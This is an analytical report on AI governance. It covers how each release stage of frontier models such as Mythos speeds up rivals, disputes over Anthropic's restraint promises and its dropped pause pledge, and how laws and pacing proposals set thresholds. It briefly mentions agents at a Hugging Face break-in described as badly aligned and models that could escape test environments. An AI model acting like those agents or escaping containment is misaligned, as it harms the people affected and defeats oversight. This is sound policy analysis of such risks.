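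The group reportedly used Mythos to build simple websites and carried out no cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could also access several other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, outsiders had access to models that Anthropic had not offered to anyone. Anthropic was investigating, and there was no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

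David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have got in, arguing only that if a random online forum could do it, a state could too. The reports describe people using the model but contain no claim that anyone copied its weights. A rival with the weights could run the model indefinitely and retrain it, whereas a few forum members with a borrowed login would need a long time to collect enough outputs for distillation.

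### Customers who use the model for AI research

A customer that builds AI can have the model write training code and debug experiments, just as the developer's own staff do. In a limited preview, this depends on which customers have access and what they may use the model for. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the permitted use was defensive security. Once the model is generally available, a rival needs only an account, unless the developer blocks this kind of work, as Anthropic partly does with Fable.

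The benefit depends on how much better the model is than what the customer already has. At Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 9% per index point, a developer whose best model is three points behind the leader's would make its research about 30% more productive by switching. A developer with an equally good model gains almost nothing. On one coding benchmark in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and Mythos 5 scored 88%, according to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, so Mythos could hardly have helped OpenAI's programmers much. This route therefore helps trailing developers catch up more than it advances the frontier.

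### Pressure on rivals to launch sooner

A developer that fears losing customers may shorten its testing or launch a model earlier. This pressure first changes what outsiders can use. It raises the best existing capability only if the developer also trains its next model sooner.

April 2026 looks like a clear case of one company's announcement prompting a rival's launch. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on the 7th, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for security work, on the 14th. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) described the OpenAI model as "hot on the heels" of Anthropic's. OpenAI also planned to open its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, although only users approved for the highest tier would get the new model. One of its researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking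 winners and losers" in cybersecurity, apparently referring to Anthropic, which had just chosen about fifty organizations to receive access to its model.

However, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) notes that OpenAI had started the program earlier in the year. A week is also very little time to prepare a model variant and new levels of vetting, so most of the work was probably under way before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could still have moved the launch date. The coverage doesn't mention an earlier plan with a different date, so it's unclear whether the restricted launch of Mythos changed OpenAI's schedule.

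The clearest change of schedule that summer came from the government, which held GPT-5.6 back from the public for 13 days. When OpenAI then announced a Thursday launch, Elon Musk said his company would release Grok 4.5 on the Wednesday. He credited good feedback from beta customers, but the timing suggests he may have been responding to OpenAI's public launch. A restricted launch may put less pressure on rivals, since their customers can't switch to a model they can't buy.

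### Which routes are open at which stage

In the table below, "open" means the route works through normal use or announcement of the model at that stage. "Partly open" means it works only for a few people, under restrictive terms, or through a leak or breach.

| Route | Internal use | Outside testing | Limited preview | Trusted access | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own research | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
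| Revenue and investment | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Partly open | Open |
| Knowledge that a capability is possible | Partly open | Partly open | Open | Open | Open |
| Distillation | Closed | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Open |
| Departing staff and theft | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open |
| Customers' AI research | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Partly open | Open |
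| Pressure on rivals | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Partly open | Open |

Some entries are debatable. A developer that shows an unreleased model to investors partly opens the second route during internal use. The distillation route is partly open during testing because some testers collect outputs in bulk, although their contracts forbid sharing them. The entries for pressure have the least evidence. If a developer publishes the weights, rivals can also distil the model and use it for research without the developer seeing it.

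### How much progress fits into the delays

The time a model spends at each stage can be converted into average progress. The frontier score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so internal use began on 24 February or earlier. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June.

| Period | Length | Average progress at 15 points a year |
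|---|---|---|
| Internal use before the Mythos announcement | 6 weeks | 1.7 points |
| Median time a released model held the lead | 7 weeks | 2.0 points |
| Start of internal use to general availability of Fable 5 | 105 days | 4.3 points |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months | 5.0 points |

A released model typically stays in front for a little over six weeks. If a rival is close, a developer that keeps a new model internal for six weeks could lose most of its lead before the launch. Much of the industry's progress may therefore be happening in models the public can't see.

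The UK AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The institute counts from the closed model's release. If the developer's staff used that model for six weeks before release, a four-month lag would be about five and a half months when counted from the start of internal use.

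The 1.7 points are six weeks converted at the industry's average rate. They don't measure how far ahead Mythos Preview was, and would be the same whether it was one point or five points better than any other model in February.

### Adding up the routes

The sum depends on how much each route matters, which nobody has measured. Two invented sets of weights, each adding up to 100 across the seven routes, illustrate how the sum varies. The first gives the developer's own research 52 and each other route 8. The second gives distillation 52 and each other route 8. An open route counts for its full weight, a partly open one for a quarter of it, and a closed one for nothing.

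| Stage reached | Own research weighted most | Imitation weighted most |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 56 | 12 |
| Outside testing | 58 | 25 |
| Limited preview | 70 | 37 |
| Trusted access | 70 | 37 |
| General availability | 94 | 94 |

The totals stop at 94 because departing staff and theft never count in full. With the research-heavy weights, more than half of the effect occurs at internal use, so a promise that takes effect at release would come too late to prevent most of it. With the imitation-heavy weights, the total passes half only at general availability, so holding back the public launch would prevent most of the effect.

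The totals also depend on the value given to a partly open route. If it counts for half instead of a quarter, the imitation-heavy total reaches 58 at the limited preview, and the halfway point moves to that stage. So if fifty customers leak a lot, previews are a concern even if the developer's own research hardly matters. The totals include a route's whole effect as soon as it opens, although six weeks of internal use help research less than a year does.

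### Whether others would have got there anyway

A model speeds up another developer only if that developer gets a capability on an earlier date than it would have without the model. The speed-up is the time between the two dates. If the developer would have had the capability by the same date anyway, copying the model may have saved it some money but no time.

On 7 May, a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who called the two models roughly on par, and reports that Mythos did slightly better on one major test. OpenAI could hardly have trained such a model from scratch in a month. Mythos may have affected when and to whom OpenAI offered its model, but OpenAI would probably have had the capability at about that time anyway. At Epoch's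 average rate, models gain about 1.2 points a month, so even a full month's speed-up would be modest.

A public model can save more time for a developer that is further behind. Anthropic says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models for its GLM-5.3, which the American government's testing center assessed as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Without those models' outputs, Z.ai might have needed months longer. We can't infer how many from the current lag of open-weight models, because distillation has already shortened it. Since the same public model can save one rival no time and another half a year, an average over all developers would hide this difference.

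Nobody can observe when a rival would have succeeded on its own, and a developer that wants to launch has an interest in believing that the date is near. Its rivals' schedules aren't independent evidence, because they may be hurrying in response to the developer. Three leading developers could each sincerely argue that the other two will succeed within a month, so their own launch speeds up nothing. All three would then launch, perhaps much earlier than any of them would have if the other two had waited.

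## What did earlier promises not to advance the frontier cover?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it. Many people who followed the company came to believe that it had promised to keep holding back. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that it beat its rivals, some of them accused the company of breaking that promise. Its defenders replied that it had never made one. The dispute drew partly on published documents and partly on people's memories of private conversations.

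### What Anthropic published in 2023

The main document is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI announced GPT-4. Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing.

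Its example was Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. By March 2023 the company had begun deploying Claude, on the grounds that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

Anthropic didn't say whether Claude was ahead of or behind public models. Holding it back to avoid demonstrating something new only makes sense if Claude was ahead of every public model in 2022, and describing the gap as "smaller" suggests that it was still slightly ahead. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, which shared the text on the forum LessWrong, read it this way and was puzzled, because an Anthropic employee had recently told them that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up a race. GPT-4 may partly explain this, since the public was already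 using it through Bing without knowing.

None of this is a promise. Anthropic wrote "We do not wish to" when explaining why it keeps some research private, and the passage about Claude describes a decision it had already made. The post does say that Anthropic planned to make a public pledge, but the pledge was to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. A company can keep that pledge and still build the strongest model in the world. Anthropic also argued in the post that it needed frontier models for its safety research, because some dangers might appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones.

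Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the delay lasted roughly six months, because the company was unsure of the model's safety properties and of whether it wanted to "kick off a race". In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). His account makes Anthropic look good, but the 2023 post confirms the main facts and predates the dispute.

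It is doubtful that the delay slowed anyone else down. In the 2023 comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one person said that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody had seen or heard about a Claude demo. Another commenter replied that building a model in secret speeds up AI less than building one that competitors hear about, and that both speed it up less than a public launch.

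### What Moskovitz and Gwern remembered

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic had made a firmer commitment, "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". That wording comes from *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz's own post has since disappeared, so the phrase survives only in other people's quotations. The people who quoted him never established when he and Amodei had talked.

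The second account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who talked with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024), Gwern wrote that he had understood the policy to be that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. However, it would "only release access to second-best models" and would wait for somebody else to raise the level before catching up. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy. For a long time Claude 2 could take in longer texts than any other decent model, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

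In both accounts, the restraint applied to releases, and in Gwern's it explicitly did not cover training. This agreement makes a simple mishearing less likely. But both accounts are memories of private talks with the same man, and Anthropic approved neither.

Amodei's recorded interviews are better evidence of what he said, though they contain less. Critics quoted two of them in the same discussion. In a Future of Life Institute interview, he said that Anthropic shouldn't be trying to build models "way bigger" than other organisations' or to stir up excitement about them. In 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but that it "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier" afterwards. The first remark concerns what Anthropic builds, whereas Moskovitz and Gwern remembered a limit on what it launches. The second suggests that the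 company's plans changed after ChatGPT, which would explain why people who talked to Amodei at different times got different impressions.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic's launch post described Claude 3 Opus, the largest of three new models, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The company also wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

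One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that either Opus didn't outperform its rivals and the launch post was misleading, or it did and Anthropic had misled everyone it had allowed to expect restraint. The critic conceded that, as far as anyone could find, the company had never explicitly promised to stay behind. But the critic said people had supported Anthropic, and perhaps taken jobs there, because they believed it wasn't racing, and found it implausible that the company, which never corrected this belief, hadn't known about it. In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

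Anthropic's defenders pointed out that nobody could cite a commitment not to advance the frontier. One Anthropic employee wrote that, before joining, he had understood the company's strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He had never understood it as a rule against advancing the state of the art. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied further scaling to safety measures and contained no promise to stay behind competitors. On this view, disappointed supporters had treated an intention, which any company may revise, as a promise.

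This reply weakens the claim that Anthropic broke a public promise, but it doesn't explain why Moskovitz and Gwern both came away with much the same understanding. If Anthropic had once had such a policy and dropped it, it had a duty to tell people, and one sentence in the scaling policy would have been enough. Several readers said they had taken the scaling policy as an addition to the earlier restraint, and its wording allowed that reading. When the next model launched in June 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still complained that Anthropic hadn't clarified which commitments it considered binding.

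Gwern saw no contradiction between the pitch to investors and the policy Amodei had described. In his view, a company can be too far ahead for newcomers to catch even if it keeps its best model internal. If a newcomer spends billions on a rival product, the company can cut its prices or release the improvement it withheld. Gwern's critics doubted that investors would put billions into a company aiming for second place. If he was right, the policy would have limited what Anthropic released to the public but not how large a lead it could build privately.

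Other defenders argued that Opus had hardly moved the frontier. Anthropic's table of results mostly compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, then a year old. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the launch post that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4. On a new test of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. The likely exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had tested the newer GPT-4 models on it.

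Benchmarks probably understated Opus a little. One commenter who had made this argument from the scores conceded, after using the model for a day, that it was noticeably better at coding and mathematics and so advanced the frontier "at least a little". The evidence supports a small advance for some kinds of work. This suggests that Anthropic did not launch a much stronger model than anyone else's, although its advertising had claimed more than a small advance.

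### What the words leave free

Moskovitz's phrase restricts only launches. Under it, Anthropic may train a model stronger than any other, let staff use that model to build its successor, and show it to testers. It is less clear whether a limited preview counts as a launch. Project Glasswing had a public announcement, named partners and prices, which is most of what people mean by a launch, but the general public couldn't use the model.

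The word "meaningfully" implies a threshold but doesn't specify how to measure it. Suppose the measure were Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier rises by an average of 15 points a year. A new model that led by one point would be about three and a half weeks ahead of the trend, which a developer could fairly call negligible. But two developers could take turns launching models one point ahead of each other and move the frontier as far as they liked, without either advancing it meaningfully. The average step from one leading model to the next is about two points, so a threshold above that would allow most record-breaking launches.

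Gwern's version handles this better, because a second-best model can't be even slightly ahead. He also explicitly remembered that Anthropic would not "ratchet capabilities up". But his version is hard to apply when a model is best at one thing and second-best at another, as with Claude 2, which was best at handling long texts. It also compares a model only with those already released. Outsiders can check that more easily, but a release that the rule forbids can become permissible as soon as a rival launches its own model.

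Gwern's wording helps in judging previews because he wrote of releasing "access", and fifty companies that use a model have access to it, whatever the developer calls the arrangement. His exact wording is limited evidence, though, because he was summarising a conversation from memory and probably wasn't choosing his words with legal precision.

Applied to Claude 3 Opus and Claude Mythos Preview, the readings give these results:

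| Reading of the promise | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful advance with a launch, where only general availability is a launch | Probably kept | Kept in April, broken on 9 June when Fable 5 went on sale |
| No meaningful advance with a launch, where a limited preview is also a launch | Probably kept | Broken by 7 April |
| Second-best models only, judged by what the general public can use | Kept on most benchmarks, probably broken on GPQA | Unaffected by the preview, broken on 9 June |
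| Second-best models only, where any customer's access counts | Kept on most benchmarks, probably broken on GPQA | Broken by 7 April |
| No model ahead of everyone else's, released or not | Unknown | Broken during internal use at the latest, if no rival had a better unreleased model |

The disagreement over Opus is about how large an advance it was. Anyone who could pay could use it, so it had clearly been launched, and the argument was over a few benchmark points and some coders' impressions. Someone who took Anthropic's advertising at its word would judge the promise "broken" rather than "probably kept".

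Anthropic's own test results leave little doubt about the size of Mythos Preview's advance. The readings differ on which stage counts. Under the strictest, the breach came with internal use, which began by February at the latest. Under the loosest, it came with the public launch in June, more than three months later. The 2024 dispute didn't have to settle this because Anthropic wasn't then selling its strongest model only to a small group of selected customers.

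The written text from 2023 covered more than the promise people remember, but required much less. Announcing that Mythos finds software flaws better than any other model demonstrates frontier capabilities, whether or not the model is generally available, so the text covers the Glasswing announcement. But it only required Anthropic to be thoughtful, and Anthropic arguably was, since it limited Mythos to about fifty organisations and explained why.

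### The pledge to pause

By 2024, Anthropic's staff were pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's commitment. The first version, of 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set out the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, referred to a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The October 2024 version still committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

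The scaling policy's pledge covered training, which Moskovitz's and Gwern's versions left unrestricted, but it applied when a model was dangerous, even if the model had no lead over competitors. Under a rule of second-best models, Anthropic may release a model once somebody else has released a better one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explained that the scaling policy instead judged a model by the harm it could do, regardless of what other companies had released, so Anthropic couldn't use a rival's dangerous model to justify releasing its own. The two rules together would have been stricter than either alone, since the scaling policy by itself let Anthropic lead by any distance as long as its protections kept up.

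On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. When it announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports with provisions for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old policy's trigger binary, and the new policy allows more flexible responses.

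Anthropic's main reason was competition. GovAI summarises the reasoning as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does. Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, carried by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

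Anthropic has a serious argument for not pausing alone. If it stopped and its rivals didn't, the best models would soon be about as capable as they would have been anyway, and a company that says it cares about safety would have less influence over how others build and use them. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause only matters when the company has something to lose by pausing. Every other leading developer can give the same reason, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

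Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post had got that impression from Anthropic employees. The commenter wrote that in almost every conversation about it, employees had contrasted any vague promises about the frontier with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

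That history makes the 2026 change worse for Anthropic's credibility than it would otherwise have been. In 2024 the company's defenders could say that people should rely on what it had written down, not on what they had heard. Two years later Anthropic withdrew the central part of what it had written. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, and by 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. A policy that a company can revise at will is still useful, because changes to it are visible and the company has to explain them, which never happened with the unwritten promise.

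Staff were already using Mythos Preview by the day version 3.0 took effect. That doesn't show that the model prompted the change, and Anthropic might have judged its protections adequate under the old rules as well.

By September 2026 Anthropic was openly claiming to advance the frontier and did not seem worried that this conflicted with its earlier statements. Amodei was by then asking the whole industry to pace itself, which is different from Anthropic holding back alone. Only the reluctance to publish capabilities research remains from the 2023 position. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions to METR's report in November, although keeping methods secret is a much smaller sacrifice for a leading company than delaying a product.

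## Where do laws, company policies and pacing proposals put the threshold?

People remember Anthropic making a promise about launches, but the pledge it wrote down and later dropped also covered training. Anyone who writes a rule for frontier models also has to choose which stage it covers. A legislator can make duties begin at the start of training, the first day of internal use or the first sale, and for a model like Mythos Preview those dates are months apart.

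Rules also differ in purpose. Most rules now in force are meant to manage risks, such as somebody using a model to make a biological weapon. They require a developer to test and protect a model, after which the developer may carry on. In the second half of 2026, people in the industry began proposing rules to slow the frontier's advance. Several proposals combine the two aims.

### Deployment in law

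The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties to two events, which Article 3 defines. "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the EU. A general-purpose model is roughly the weights, and a system is the model plus the interface and tools people need to use it.

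Neither payment nor the number of customers matters under these definitions. The developer with fifty customers would probably count as having placed its model on the market as soon as one European company among them got access, so a limited preview is treated the same as general availability.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies four readings under which it would. A developer's own use of a system in the EU may count as putting it into service. Use in the developer's own business may count as placing the system on the market. Staff in an EU office may count as "deployers", the Act's word for users. The Act may also apply if somebody in the EU uses the output, for example when a model running in California writes code for colleagues in Dublin.

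The main difficulty is that a developer "puts into service" only systems, whereas the Act's duties for frontier developers apply to models. Apollo answers with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system. Staff rarely work with bare weights rather than a model that has tools and permissions, so most internal use would qualify. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, which seems fairly essential to Anthropic's products. A model that only sorted the staff's email would probably be exempt.

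Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, including pre-training, the first and most expensive phase of training. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used only for scientific research. Apollo's examples include models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it, and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks. On Apollo's reading, a model that helps build next year's commercial model isn't exempt, because it serves product development. The European Commission could interpret "scientific research" more generously, and Apollo calls the whole matter an open question. If Apollo is right, the Act applies from the day staff begin real work with a model, but a training run alone doesn't trigger it.

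The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which several developers have signed, fills part of this gap. Signatories run lighter tests at chosen points during development and send the EU's AI Office a full report before they place the model on the market. The report's deadline therefore depends on how the Act defines that term, and a developer that doesn't count internal use as placing a model on the market could use one for months before the report was due.

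California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, handles the two stages separately. It defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", excluding access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Giving fifty companies a model for their own work therefore counts as deployment, while giving METR access to evaluate it does not. Goodfire's debugging of OpenAI's training runs would probably fall under "developing".

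SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, but it still regulates it. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, as Apollo quotes the law, and send summaries of those assessments to the state. The law mostly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It doesn't make them wait before using a model or limit how capable the model may be.

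A developer can also write that framework with the law in mind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". There can be a legitimate reason to keep two, since a company may want to promise more than it could safely be fined for breaking. But the law then enforces whichever document the company chose to submit.

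New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation. Under that wording, Mythos Preview would have been deployed when Anthropic's engineers started writing production code with it. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, so it also treats internal use and deployment as separate.

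Like all these laws, the federal law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would have regulated risk. Anthropic (2026) wanted it to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and used revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. A government agency could have blocked or withdrawn unsafe models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive compared this to aviation, where an aircraft has to pass inspection before it ships. But an AI developer can use an uninspected model to help design the next one, which an aircraft manufacturer can't do with an uninspected aeroplane.

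### Stages in company policies

The trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is deployment for models with "High" dangerous capability and development for models with "Critical" capability. This difference makes sense because a model that can help an amateur attacker does little harm until amateurs have access to it, while a model that could break out of a test environment is dangerous as soon as it runs.

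OpenAI's framework works less well as a limit on the frontier, because its levels measure dangerous skills in particular fields. A model far better than any other at contract law wouldn't reach the High level through that skill. The safety reviews OpenAI requires between its three stages are well timed to catch such a model, but a safe model would pass them however far ahead it was.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Before releasing a model at such a level externally, Google reviews the evidence that it is safe. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of these company policies, this one comes closest to treating help with AI research as a trigger. The review is still about whether the deployment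 is safe, and Google decides what counts as large-scale.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's policy requires further safeguards as models reach certain capability and risk thresholds. The policy no longer requires the company to stop automatically at any stage. In February, the company dropped its pledge to pause, and its firmest commitments about timing have since come from its chief executive's essays.

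### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin counts it among the earlier calls that OpenAI's later proposals built on (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the letter's title the theme of an essay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

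Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit, but they don't slow development themselves, and the limits were to come in the later steps. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he raised a possible "speed limit" on self-improvement, but only as a subject for global talks.

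Elon Musk endorsed the essay but put the threshold at a much later stage. According to Outlook India, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. This would limit only what the public can use.

By November Amodei had moved his speed limit into a proposal for national law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, which apply at different stages:

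- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a model's risks before training it or deploying it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators.** They would have employee-like access and could examine work at every stage.
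- **A speed limit.** A company would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- **Pacing.** The law would block "the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him.

The first three are ordinary risk management, though the assessment comes earlier than in the June framework. The speed limit differs because no test result ends the wait. It also restricts one use of a model rather than access to it, so a company could presumably sell the new model to the public on the first day while its own researchers were still waiting to build a successor with it.

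Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

The wait probably has little effect on speed, because researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model has a three-point lead on Epoch AI's index, which would make research 30% more productive at the rough rate given earlier. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken them about 11 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by about three days. Waits of 60 and 90 days would delay it by about 14 and 21 days. More importantly, a 14-day wait gives staff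 some time to find out what is wrong with a model before it helps write its successor's training code.

Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January. In the meantime, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to WPXI, Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, so by the end of November it was delaying models at three stages.

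If a rival was six weeks behind, Anthropic could lose its lead because of the delay. But the delay would not necessarily slow Anthropic's long-run progress by the full six weeks, because researchers can improve the training recipe while they wait to start in January.

Amodei thinks a responsible company has more influence on others when it leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could pull others towards better safety from second or joint first place, which Amodei partly concedes. Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports and tests will restrain a company that sets out to game them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, Common Dreams reports. Such a law would put the threshold at building the model, before anyone had used it.

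### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's proposals use a capability threshold instead of a waiting period. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". He asked developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

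A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 to the four tokens that actually appear next in a file of computer code. Without their minus signs, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.92. Their average, 0.83, is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.3. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

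A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Its log-perplexity would be 0.68 and its perplexity about 2.0. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the log-perplexities that OpenAI published, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. These numbers can't be perplexities, as some coverage calls them, because the lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that predicts every token correctly and with certainty.

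If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 about 47%. The window Pachocki is watching corresponds to about 50%. Modest improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what the models can do.

One reason to consider perplexity as a threshold is that it may indicate a jump in ability without identifying the skill. A rule about dangerous skills needs a test for each one, and nobody writes a test for a skill they haven't thought of. Perplexity can also be measured during pre-training, before anybody has used the finished model.

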